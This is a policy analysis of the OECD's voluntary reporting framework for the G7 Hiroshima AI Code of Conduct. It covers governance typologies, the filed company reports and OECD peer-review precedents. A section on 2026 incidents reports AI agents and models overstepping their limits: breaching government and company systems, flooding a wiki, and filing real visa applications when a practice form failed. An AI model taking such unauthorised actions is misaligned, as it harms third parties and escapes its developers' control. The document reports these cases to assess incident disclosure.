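Monitoring comes up again under enforcement, this time alongside bans, export controls and licences. Enforcing institutions aim to prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of something dangerous, and the usual model is the IAEA's Department of Safeguards. They mostly monitor states, although several proposals in the review would reach developers directly. In one, OpenAI's Sam Altman and colleagues suggest an international authority that could inspect AI systems and require audits. The OECD has no power to prevent any of these harms, so the framework does not belong in this category. It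 slightly resembles confidence-building measures, which Maas and Villalobos include because such measures make conduct more visible, but states use those mainly to keep military tensions from escalating.

Another mismatch is that Maas and Villalobos concentrate on proposals for new institutions, while the G7 gave the reporting work to the OECD, which already existed. They would call this adapting an existing institution to AI, an approach they describe in their introduction but mostly leave aside.

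### The G7 body that Klein and Patrick imagined

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick expect AI to be governed not by a single organisation but by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Its four functions would be building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising regulation, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security.

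Klein and Patrick place both norm-setting and monitoring under the function of setting standards. This function establishes "common standards for [AI's] responsible development and use by state and nonstate actors". They want it to eventually include "mechanisms to monitor the implementation of and verify compliance with" these standards, even voluntary ones. This helps in placing the OECD framework, because it means that a non-binding code can still be monitored.

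Klein and Patrick's precedents mostly concern states, however. ICAO audits how governments implement aviation standards but does not audit the industry. A similar body for AI would examine Japan, and the booking-agent company in Osaka would deal only with Japanese regulators. The International Labour Organization gives employers and workers a formal role in making rules, but member states are the ones that must report on how they comply. Klein and Patrick also mention the Paris Agreement's reporting system and the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which countries assess each other's human rights records. They think "similar self-reporting and peer review arrangements" could work for AI.

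Klein and Patrick suggested something close to the framework in March 2024, eleven months before the OECD opened it. They wrote that the G7 could create a body to "assess national implementation of the nonbinding Hiroshima Code of Conduct". The G7 did arrange for reporting on the Code, but the reports come from companies instead of countries, and the OECD publishes them without assessing them. Klein and Patrick's model for such a club was the FATF, which the G7 founded in 1989. It classifies countries by whether they follow its standards, and banks tend to reduce their business with the countries it blacklists. The OECD does not grade companies, so investors and customers have no comparable signal to act on.

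The framework also fits part of the scientific function that Klein and Patrick describe. They want a scientific body to run a registry of up-to-date information about advanced civilian AI research, on the grounds that companies do most of that research and share too little about it. The OECD's register contains some of this information, but companies update their reports about once a year and write more about how they manage risk than about what their newest systems can do.

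Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, also use the idea of a regime complex, but call the present one weak because its institutions mostly work separately. They cite the Hiroshima process as an exception, since the G7 drew on work by the OECD and the Global Partnership. They also suggest that the OECD could serve as a stopgap source of expert guidance and publish indicators and rankings that put peer pressure on states. The framework has strengthened the link between the G7 and the OECD, but it has not produced this peer pressure, because its reports contain little about governments and the OECD does not rank anyone.

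### The UN advisory body's scale from soft to hard

In December 2023 the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, proposed seven functions for international AI governance in its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report arranges them by "institutional hardness", from scanning for new developments at the soft end to compliance and accountability at the hard end. It also divides them into 15 subfunctions and estimates how long each would take to set up. The group had looked for gaps in nine existing initiatives, including the Hiroshima process.

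It describes norm elaboration as convening interested parties to assess the need for, and negotiate, "non-binding and binding frameworks, treaties, or other regimes for AI". The G7's work on the Code was a small version of this, with seven countries and the EU in place of the whole UN. The group defines monitoring and verification much more narrowly, as developing oversight schemes to ensure that the design, deployment and use of AI systems are "in compliance with applicable international law". This definition covers AI systems, and so companies as well as states, which makes it fit the framework better than most definitions do. But the Code is not international law, and the OECD does not verify anything.

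The framework could also fit under the second-hardest function, which the UN AI Advisory Body labels "reporting and peer review" in its diagram. The label sounds like a description of the OECD, but the framework includes only the reporting. The text accompanying the diagram is about monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses, functions inspired by the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. The OECD's questionnaire covers how companies manage incidents, but an annual account of a company's practices is of little use for warning of emergencies.

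The framework fits better further down the scale, under policy harmonisation, which the group describes as "surfacing best practices for norms and rules" and aligning soft and hard law. The group also lists convening and peer-to-peer learning. Bogen and colleagues similarly describe the framework as a means of transparency and mutual learning. The group's timetable also supports this placement. It expected policy harmonisation to take one to two years to establish, and monitoring and verification to take more than three. The OECD opened the framework after 14 months.

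The group would not have considered that enough. It argued that AI governance in many countries amounted to developers and users policing themselves, and that protecting the public interest required binding norms that governments enforce. A later United Nations system white paper likewise links compliance and monitoring to audits, inspections and certifications, which is close to Ho and colleagues' narrower definition.

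### Typologies from 2025 and 2026

Several newer schemes define monitoring in ways that exclude the framework. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions: national regulation, an agency like the IAEA, a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership between allied governments and companies. Government AI safety institutes would agree on the best way to test models and then build it into their countries' regulation. This shared testing practice would count as a standard and help prepare for international safeguards and monitoring. A company's own description of its testing could inform that work but would not be part of it.

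*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as anything that makes a party more confident that "the other is following the agreed-upon rules", usually by exposing violations. It treats self-reporting as a supplement to verification. On this view, the framework provides self-reporting without verification. An honest report may well increase a reader's confidence in a company, but the OECD has no means of detecting a dishonest one.

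The nuclear comparison helps explain why so many authors think of monitoring as inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found nuclear models especially prominent in proposals on catastrophic risk and international security. The G7 built the Code on the OECD AI Principles, which Hatz associates with a different tradition of product safety and responsible innovation. The framework therefore fits the typologies poorly partly because their categories come from another tradition. But product safety law also relies on inspectors and tests, so this difference does not excuse the framework's lack of checks.

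*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft report, "Decoding AI Governance", that sorts instruments instead of institutions. The report places instruments in layers by how abstract they are, plots them against themes such as safety and transparency, and traces the connections between them. An "anchor" is an instrument that others build on, and a "hook" is one that builds on an anchor. The report classifies the reporting framework as an anchor for instruments on identifying and managing risk, and as a hook where it connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

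This classification shows where the framework stands among other texts, but not what the OECD does with the reports, because an instrument can be an anchor whether or not anyone checks compliance with it. The classification may also be generous. Experts who discussed the draft in April 2026 cited the framework as an emerging anchor, but they also warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments count as foundations that the term stops being useful. According to Tanner and colleagues, they thought the OECD AI Principles came closest to being a universal anchor.

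Tanner and colleagues share Klein and Patrick's assumption that AI governance will stay spread across many bodies. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend this as an advantage, because a network can adapt quickly and survive the failure of any one part. If they are right, the OECD's inability to verify reports matters less, provided that some other part of the network can and does verify them.

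### The framework under each scheme

The table lists the Code and the reporting procedure separately where they belong in different categories. Ho and colleagues appear in two rows because their two accounts of monitoring give different results.

| Scheme | Best category | Fit | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, definition in the list | Code: norm-setting. Procedure: at most, support for implementation | The G7 set guidelines for developers, and the OECD gives companies a structure for applying them | No audits, evaluations, certificates or licences, so no monitoring |
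| Ho and colleagues, later discussion | Procedure: monitoring, at or just past the least intrusive end | Companies report on their own conduct in relation to an international code | Reports describe practices more than compliance; reporting is optional and nobody reviews the content |
| Maas and Villalobos | Code: political consensus-building and norm-setting. Procedure: coordination of policy | The OECD and G7 are named examples; the questionnaire overlaps with EU rules | Definitions centre on states; the OECD neither certifies nor enforces |
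| Klein and Patrick | Setting standards and harmonising regulation | Monitoring may cover voluntary standards, and self-reporting is among their examples | They imagined a body that assesses countries; the OECD publishes company reports unassessed |
| UN AI Advisory Body | Code: norm elaboration. Procedure: policy harmonisation and peer learning | Published reports can spread good practice | No verification, no peer review, and no international law to comply with |
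| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Self-reporting that accompanies verification | Reports can add to a reader's confidence | No means of detecting violations |
| Tanner and colleagues | Anchor for risk management; hook to the AI Act | Other instruments can build on it | Leaves open whether anyone checks conduct |

The Code fits any typology that has a category for norm-setting. The disagreement is over whether the reporting procedure counts as monitoring, which depends on who compares a company's conduct with the Code. The OECD does the first half of monitoring by collecting the information, and its published analyses compare companies' answers with one another. It does not judge whether any particular company has followed the Code, leaving that half to researchers, journalists, customers and regulators, if they choose to do it.

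The questionnaire also sets some norms of its own, which these classifications tend to leave out. None of the Code's 11 actions deals specifically with AI agents, but version 2.0 of the questionnaire includes a checklist of controls for them. Although the OECD does not tell companies to adopt these controls, the checklist shows fairly clearly what a careful developer would have in place. For a small firm like the one in Osaka, it may be more useful guidance than anything in the Code.

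## Self-reporting: who has filed and what the reports contain

Under the framework, organisations report on their own conduct. Filing is voluntary, so any pattern in the reports describes only the organisations that chose to file, and who they are matters almost as much as what their reports contain.

### Who was in the register on 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's register contained 60 reports from 44 organisations. Twenty-five answer version 1 of the questionnaire. The OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026 and added four more in November.

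| Country | Version 1 | 2 October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 4 |

Two G7 countries, Italy and the United Kingdom, have no organisations in the register. This is surprising because Italy commissioned the framework during its presidency and British organisations took part in the pilot.

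Of the 25 organisations that filed under version 1, 16 have filed again. That count includes Google, although each round has one unnamed American entry. The 2025 entry must be Google's, because Bogen and colleagues include the company in their table of that year's reports, and the 2026 entry very probably is too. Of the nine organisations that have not filed again, six became overdue in the spring and three not until October or November. Among the 24 organisations whose size Bogen and colleagues recorded, 12 of the 18 large ones and three of the six smaller ones filed again. These numbers are too small to show that small firms are more likely to drop out.

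Fifteen organisations in the October batch were new, and most of them use or adapt AI in a particular line of business. They include the Paris public transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Canada's Cohere is the only newcomer known mainly for building its own large language models. So far, Version 2.0 has added many more users of AI to the register than leading developers.

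Nine of the 15 newcomers are French, whereas version 1 had no French filers. The increase coincides with France's G7 presidency and the launch of version 2.0 in Paris. The launch probably helped, since seven of the nine had pledged to file when the OECD announced the new version. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, likewise supplied more first-round reports than any other country. But holding the presidency is not enough, since Italy is absent and Canada had only two filers in the year it presided. The number of these French companies that file again in 2027, when another country holds the presidency, will be a better test of French interest.

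Pledges have been a poor guide to who files. In May 2026 the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to complete a report under version 2.0, and 20 of them had done so by 30 November. The 35 that had not included Amazon, SoftBank, Mistral AI, Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Zalando. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT filed without appearing on the list. The pledge had no deadline of its own, so some of the 35 may still file, but writing a report takes much more work than adding a name to a list at a G7 event.

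Among major developers, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI, Apple, IBM and Nvidia did not file in either round, and Chinese developers cannot take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have filed twice, and Google almost certainly has too, so the register has good coverage of the companies with the strongest models. But readers cannot use it to compare those companies with developers that prefer not to describe their practices, for which an outside account would be most useful.

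The register also shows a delay in publication. Each entry has a "reporting period", which seems to be the quarter in which the organisation filed, because it matches the date beside it for 24 of the 25 version 1 reports. If so, the OECD received 16 of the 31 reports in the October batch by the end of June and took at least three months to publish them. These include Anthropic's report and the unnamed one that is probably Google's. OpenAI and Microsoft filed in the third quarter.

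### Why the first round has four different totals

Published accounts of the first round put the number of reports at 19, 20, 24 or 25, and each figure was correct at some point. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first reports in spring 2025, names 19 filers, though its list has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. TELUS Digital filed the 20th report in late May. Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Milestone followed in the autumn, and Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reports at the end of November. Infosys filed the 25th on 29 December, about three weeks before Bogen and colleagues published their study.

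The OECD's 2025 paper analysed only 20 of the 25 reports. It appeared in September 2025, before the last five organisations had filed, so its findings do not cover Amazon, Hitachi or Infosys. The OECD's overview page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the impression that the paper analysed all 25, and the OECD repeated this in its post of 23 November 2026.

### The OECD's reading of the first 20 reports

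*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, compares the answers under each of the seven themes and describes practices as the organisations reported them. The OECD condensed the paper's results into ten points in a blog post, *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

The clearest differences were between large and small organisations. Larger technology companies paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Smaller organisations more often wrote about risks in a particular application. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (at helping someone build a weapon, for example) that trigger extra safeguards. A few organisations were also looking into the security problems that artificial general intelligence might create.

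Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish "model cards" or "system cards", which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. Those that sell to other businesses mostly gave such information to their customers in contracts, where the public cannot see it. Many organisations said they worked with governments and academics, but fewer had links with civil society groups.

Nearly all reporting organisations described some way of telling users that they were dealing with an AI, such as a notice in the product or a line in the terms of use. Technical methods of identifying AI-generated content were much rarer. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and cryptographic signatures, which can show where a picture or text came from even after someone has copied it, but the OECD found that adoption remained limited. Most reporting organisations had barely begun to use technical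 means to carry out the seventh action in the Code.

Several of the ten points concern change over time, and the evidence for these is much weaker. The OECD reports that investment in safety research is "growing", that incident management is "expanding" and that companies are more willing to share lessons from their failures. Without earlier figures for comparison, one round of reports can show at most that organisations describe themselves as doing more than before, as one would expect in a voluntary public report. The post's conclusion that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception" has even less support, because it rests on 20 organisations that had volunteered to be transparent.

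The participants also asked the OECD for clearer guidance, simpler forms and separate questions for different roles, and version 2.0 provided much of this. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, a view that researchers at the University of Tokyo also heard in interviews. They argued that ranking would punish honesty, which is a fair concern, since a company that admits to a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But companies with thin reports have just as much reason to oppose ranking, and the OECD's summary does not separate the two motives.

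### What Bogen and colleagues found in 24 reports

Bogen and colleagues wanted to reach people the earlier research had missed. They read all 24 reports then available and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and practitioners at large developers and deployers. They also ran a survey that drew 110 responses. It had 8 to 20 mostly open-ended questions, depending on how well respondents knew the framework and whether their organisation had filed a report. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation, ahead of companies, public interest groups and policymakers.

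The reports differed widely in scope and perspective. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details about particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, with the rest somewhere in between. Customers could easily have trouble comparing two suppliers, because one might have written about a model and the other about its ethics committee.

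The reports varied just as much in length. The page counts in the study's appendix total 500 and range from 9 for the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI to 60 for Microsoft. Half of the reports ran to 17 pages or fewer. None of the nine Japanese reports was longer than 18 pages, while the American ones ranged from 10 to 60. Length is a weak indicator of substance, though. TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, even though the company marked several sections as not applicable.

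Bogen and colleagues found that the companies that build the largest models may give less detail in the report itself, even though they have the most staff to write it and face the most public scrutiny. Some wrote at length about their governance but were vague about how it worked in practice. Others mainly linked to documents they had already published.

Anthropic was an extreme case of the second approach. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to the Transparency Hub on the company's website, and most of those add nothing of substance. The other three are a "yes" on using incident reports, a description of staff training, and an explanation of how users know they are talking to an AI. The report is 10 pages long, less than half the length of the one from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than 10 staff.

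Linking spared Anthropic from having to keep a second version of its existing information up to date, and a reader who follows the links may learn more than from another company's two-paragraph answer. But a company can rewrite its website at any time, so the report does not preserve what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues argue that links in general make it hard to compare companies, and harder still to see how one company has changed. They recommend that organisations answer in the form itself, even if that means copying and pasting.

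Telecoms operators and IT services firms described thorough procedures, but these were mostly their ordinary corporate risk management with AI added, and had little to do with the dangers of the most advanced models. Smaller developers wrote in detail about testing and much less about who in the company was responsible for what. Some small firms also used the report partly as advertising, trying to look more mature than their size would suggest by listing the many standards they followed.

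Nearly all the reports shared two weaknesses. Organisations rarely separated current practices from plans and trials, and they gave few numbers. Many described red teaming but seldom included an error rate or test score that would let a reader judge whether it worked. On privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questionnaire, which asked organisations to document their approach but not to report how well it performed.

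Despite this, the study is broadly favourable to the framework. Organisations that filed said the process had helped them clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together, which matches what participants told the OECD. Potential customers could learn how a supplier organises its risk management. Bogen and colleagues also thought the G7's backing made the framework unusually well suited to building agreement on what careful practice looks like. Their recommendations include letting users filter reports by type and size of organisation, and having companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what result.

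The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail, but recruitment deliberately targeted people who were less familiar with it, so that share is not an estimate for the AI field as a whole. Only respondents whose organisations had filed were asked whether filing had led to internal changes, and only 24 organisations worldwide had filed. The study's judgements about the reports are more solid because anyone can check them against the reports, but the reports alone could not establish whether the practices they describe exist.

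### AI agents in the second round

Version 2.0 uses tick boxes, so the results of the second round are closer to statistics. The OECD has begun to publish them in a series of posts. The first, on 23 November, covered who had reported and how they manage risk. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, followed on 1 December. Both use the 31 reports from the October batch.

Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have only a handful for internal research, while one describes agent features across thousands of product releases. The OECD counted how many of the 26 reported particular practices.

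| Practice reported | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific ways of identifying the risks of agents | 20 |
| Agents covered in risk management across the system's lifecycle | 16 |
| Risk assessment of the whole system around the agent | 8 |

The last row is probably the most important, because an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools it can use, the data and memory it can draw on, and the other systems it connects to. A model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage if it can send emails or change a database. Only eight organisations described an assessment that took all of this into account. One of them, a firm with fewer than 10 staff, examines each AI tool for the connections it has and "what it could do without human action".

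These figures are more informative than anything from the first round, but they only count what organisations wrote. An organisation may assess its whole system without mentioning it, which would make eight too low. It may also describe an assessment that it carries out badly or rarely. The count of six organisations that run agents but reported no specific way of identifying the risks is more reliable, since an organisation has little reason to leave out a practice that would make it look good. If nearly a quarter of these volunteers had nothing to report, the share could well be higher among organisations that did not submit reports.

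### Comparing the reports with the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems from several leading developers took harmful or unauthorised actions in the real world. These incidents can be used to test how much a reader could have learned about such risks from the reports. Until 2 October, the register held only first-round reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies had filed nine minutes apart on the evening of 15 April 2025, the OECD's deadline.

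Version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire includes a yes-or-no question on whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. Related questions cover how outsiders can report problems and how the organisation secures its tests. The table compares Anthropic's answers with those in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

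| Question, in short | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders report incidents and vulnerabilities? | Yes, through a disclosure policy, a feedback form on model behaviour and a programme that pays people for finding flaws | See the Transparency Hub |
| When and how do you test in secure environments? | For unreleased models, sensitive data and some simulated attacks, with restricted access, logging and monitoring | See the Transparency Hub |

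OpenAI's answers are more helpful. A security researcher who had found a flaw would have known from them where to report it. OpenAI also wrote that it oversees advanced agents through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior", which shows that the company had thought about agents more than a year before the OECD asked about them.

In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed the systems of four Australian government agencies. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company apologised and named the agencies on 29 September. OpenAI agents also breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In another case, agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. By mid-September OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour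 that departs from what a system's developers or users intend (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

None of this proves that OpenAI's 2025 answers were false. The company did not promise that its monitoring would catch everything, and 14 months is a long time in AI development. But the answers would have read the same whether the monitoring covered every agent or only a few, and whether it caught nearly all unsafe actions or half of them. They also describe how outsiders can report problems to OpenAI, whereas the Australian case raised the question of how OpenAI informs outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

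Anthropic's incidents were different, and at least some began in testing. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations between April and July. The test environments had been set up wrongly. Anthropic temporarily halted some training and tightened its security. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a separate case, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

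Anthropic's 2025 report would have done little to help readers anticipate either case. On secure testing, it refers them to a section of the Transparency Hub called "Security During External Testing". On whether Anthropic shares information about incidents and reports them publicly, it cites the hub again and adds only that the company had signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement covers exchanges between companies, so members of the public could not have learned anything through it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement worked in practice.

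Both cases also illustrate the risk that only eight organisations said they assess. The danger came from the model's surroundings, such as a test environment with a connection it should not have had, or a live website the model could reach when the practice site failed. A report that covers only how a company evaluates its models would leave out this risk.

The companies' second reports became public on 2 October, but their filing dates limit which events they could cover. If Anthropic filed by the end of June, as its reporting period suggests, it could not have described anything that happened in July or the visa applications its model made in August. The same limit applies to the unnamed report that is probably Google's. OpenAI filed between July and September, so it could have covered the events of June, but a company can complete the questionnaire without mentioning any incident.

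Other regimes set much shorter deadlines. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Those reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the wiki posts did not clearly fit any of the categories. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it began designing a process for reporting them to federal officials.

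Binding rules did not make these incidents public either. The research organisation GovAI, in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the public learned of them from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. So it would be unfair to fault only the OECD's framework, which has far less authority than these legal regimes.

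The framework could still help outsiders hold a company to what it has reported. For comparison, Anthropic published a report outside the framework in February 2026 that rated the risk from its models as very low. In August it corrected the rating to low after discovering that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors while its filters against help with biological weapons were off (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The February report had not covered the platforms where those conversations took place. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

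This was also self-reporting, and no attestation of honesty would have prevented the failure, because the company did not know about the gap. But the February rating was specific enough to turn out wrong, so Anthropic had something to correct. A company that answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports can hardly turn out to be wrong. If the OECD asked how many serious incidents a company had in the past year, and how many days it took to tell the people affected, a journalist or a breached company could compare the answer with what they knew.

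## Peer review: how OECD states examine each other

When the OECD reviews a member state, officials from other governments are responsible for checking the state's self-report. The government under review answers a questionnaire about, for example, its aid programme or anti-bribery laws. The officials then look for evidence that the answers are right, question the country's representatives and publish their conclusions. The OECD has used this method, called peer review, since its foundation, and other international organisations have copied it. According to the OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), a review can cover economic policy, education, health, the environment, energy or any other field.

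### What counts as a peer review

The usual definition of peer review comes from *Peer Review* (2002) by Fabrizio Pagani, a member of the OECD's legal staff. He defines it as a methodical assessment of a state's performance by other states. The aim is to help the reviewed state make better policy, adopt good practices and comply with agreed standards.

A court also examines what a state has done, but its judgment binds the losing side, whereas a peer review ends in recommendations that a state can ignore with some damage to its reputation. A fact-finding mission tries to establish what happened in a particular episode. Peer reviewers may have to do some of that, but they examine a whole area of policy and return to it every few years. Reporting, in which someone fills in a questionnaire and an organisation collects the answers, is the closest to what the OECD does with AI companies. Peer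 reviews usually begin this way too, but Pagani's definition also requires other states to assess the answers.

Pagani treats peer pressure as a separate but related idea. It is the discomfort a government feels when its equals question it or when a critical report appears in its newspapers. Peer review also depends on states taking turns. As the OECD puts it, "Today's reviewers will be in the hot seat themselves tomorrow." This rotation discourages unfair reviews and makes criticism easier to accept.

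*OECD and harder governance* describes six stages in a typical review. A team forms and prepares a desk study, visits the country, and drafts a report. Experts from all member countries then discuss the preliminary findings in Paris, the OECD publishes the report, and a follow-up checks whether the country has acted on the recommendations. Before the review begins, the states must agree on the criteria, which range from shared policy goals to binding law, and the reviewed government normally gives its own account.

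### Aid reviews: mostly non-binding standards

The Development Assistance Committee (DAC) is the OECD's forum for governments that give foreign aid. Its members review one another against mostly non-binding standards, such as DAC recommendations and commitments the reviewed government chose for itself. The members also control the review method. They discussed the current version in December 2022, proposed amendments and approved the result in writing, according to the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023).

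Italy's latest review, which the OECD published in 2026, shows what this involves. According to the report, two officials from Germany and two from Iceland served as examiners, and the work took from June to November 2025. Italy wrote a self-assessment. The team also held many consultations and received written contributions from 24 partners, including other governments, multilateral organisations, charities and academics. These contributions gave the examiners accounts of Italian aid that Italy had not written, although some of the partners may depend on Italian money and could therefore have been careful about what they wrote.

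The OECD described the later steps in an earlier review of Italy, for which the examiners came from New Zealand and Spain. The team visited a country that received Italian aid and met its officials, members of parliament and civil society groups. The secretariat drafted a report, and senior Italian officials then answered the Committee's questions at a meeting in Paris.

These reviews are meant to promote accountability and learning. The 2026 report highlights Italian practices that other donors might want to copy, and reviewers also check what a country has done about the previous recommendations. But years can pass before that check. The OECD's *DAC Peer Review Reference Guide 2015-2016* (2014) gives an interval of four to five years between reviews, and the OECD's *Peer reviews of DAC members* now gives five to six.

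### Bribery reviews: a binding convention

The Working Group on Bribery reviews how states apply the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, a treaty that requires them to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Phase 1 of its reviews covers the wording of a country's laws, Phase 2 covers how the country applies them, and Phases 3 and 4 mainly cover whether it investigates and punishes offenders.

*The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (Jongen, 2018) describes several features that make these reviews unusually strict. The Group publishes every report and adopts it by "consensus minus one", so the reviewed state has no vote and cannot block criticism of itself. A country that has not done enough about earlier recommendations cannot move on to the next phase, and the Group can make it repeat a review. Civil society groups and companies have no formal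 role, but the examiners consult them informally during visits.

### Britain, BAE and the Bribery Act

Britain ratified the convention in December 1998, and within a year the Working Group had expressed "serious concerns" about its laws. The main statutes, from 1889 and 1906, did not mention foreign officials, but the government insisted that they covered foreign bribery. In June 2000 it promised a new law, according to Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008), but in 2001 Parliament only amended the old offences to cover foreign officials explicitly. The Working Group asked for a comprehensive statute in 2002. A draft bill followed in 2003, a parliamentary committee criticised it, and the government promised a revised version that never appeared. The Working Group repeated its request in March 2005. That December, the government abandoned the bill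 and started another consultation.

Meanwhile, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating alleged bribery by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems in its Al Yamamah contracts with Saudi Arabia. The SFO dropped the case on 14 December 2006, after officials warned that Saudi Arabia might stop cooperating on security if the investigation continued, and that British lives were at risk. Article 5 of the convention forbids prosecutors from being influenced by the national economic interest or by relations with another state. The British government argued that the article allowed the decision because it does not mention national security.

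The Working Group publicly expressed serious concern in January 2007. In March, the OECD (2007) announced a further examination of Britain, which became known as Phase 2 *bis*. Canada and France each supplied three examiners, and four members of the secretariat supported them. The team sent the government 125 questions and spent three days in London in April 2008.

The resulting report, the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), shows what reviewers can do with a poor self-report. The government had left many questions unanswered, including some about Al Yamamah, and because it had not numbered its answers, the examiners had trouble telling which were missing. Two campaign groups had challenged the SFO's decision in court, and the government released internal documents and witness statements during the case. The examiners used these to reconstruct how officials had reached the decision.

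They found that the SFO's director had relied mainly on the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia to judge the security risk. The ambassador appeared to have helped negotiate a large sale of fighter aircraft to the Saudi government. The SFO never consulted the security services directly, and almost nobody had considered any response to the Saudi threats other than dropping the case. Ministers had also stressed the possible damage to exports and to relations with Saudi Arabia, considerations that Article 5 rules out.

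The High Court ruled on 10 April 2008 that the decision was unlawful, but the House of Lords overturned that ruling on 30 July, according to *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008) by Campaign Against Arms Trade, one of the two groups that had brought the case. The Lords' ruling settled the matter in British law, but the Working Group was reviewing Britain under the convention and adopted a very critical report on 16 October. In announcing the report, the OECD (2008) pointed out that Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for foreign bribery in the ten years since ratification.

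The Working Group asked for a modern bribery law, effective corporate liability and an end to the Attorney General's power to block prosecutions. It also required Britain to submit a written progress report at each of the Group's quarterly meetings, and asked to speak to the Law Commission, which was drafting the reform, before the Commission published its proposals. It then warned that without a new law, business partners and development banks might need to scrutinise British companies more closely, which added a possible commercial cost to the embarrassment.

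Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, which created a separate offence of bribing a foreign official and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery.

Jongen notes that the Working Group has received credit for mobilising the support the Act needed, but the source for this is Mark Pieth, who chaired the Group at the time (as the OECD's annual report for 2008 shows). There are good reasons to give the reviews less credit. The Law Commission had called the old law "uncertain and inconsistent" in 1998, before the first review, so the idea of reform came from within Britain. For most of a decade, the government responded to the Working Group with consultations and unfulfilled promises. The dropped BAE case, the lawsuit and the press attention changed the politics in a way that earlier recommendations had not.

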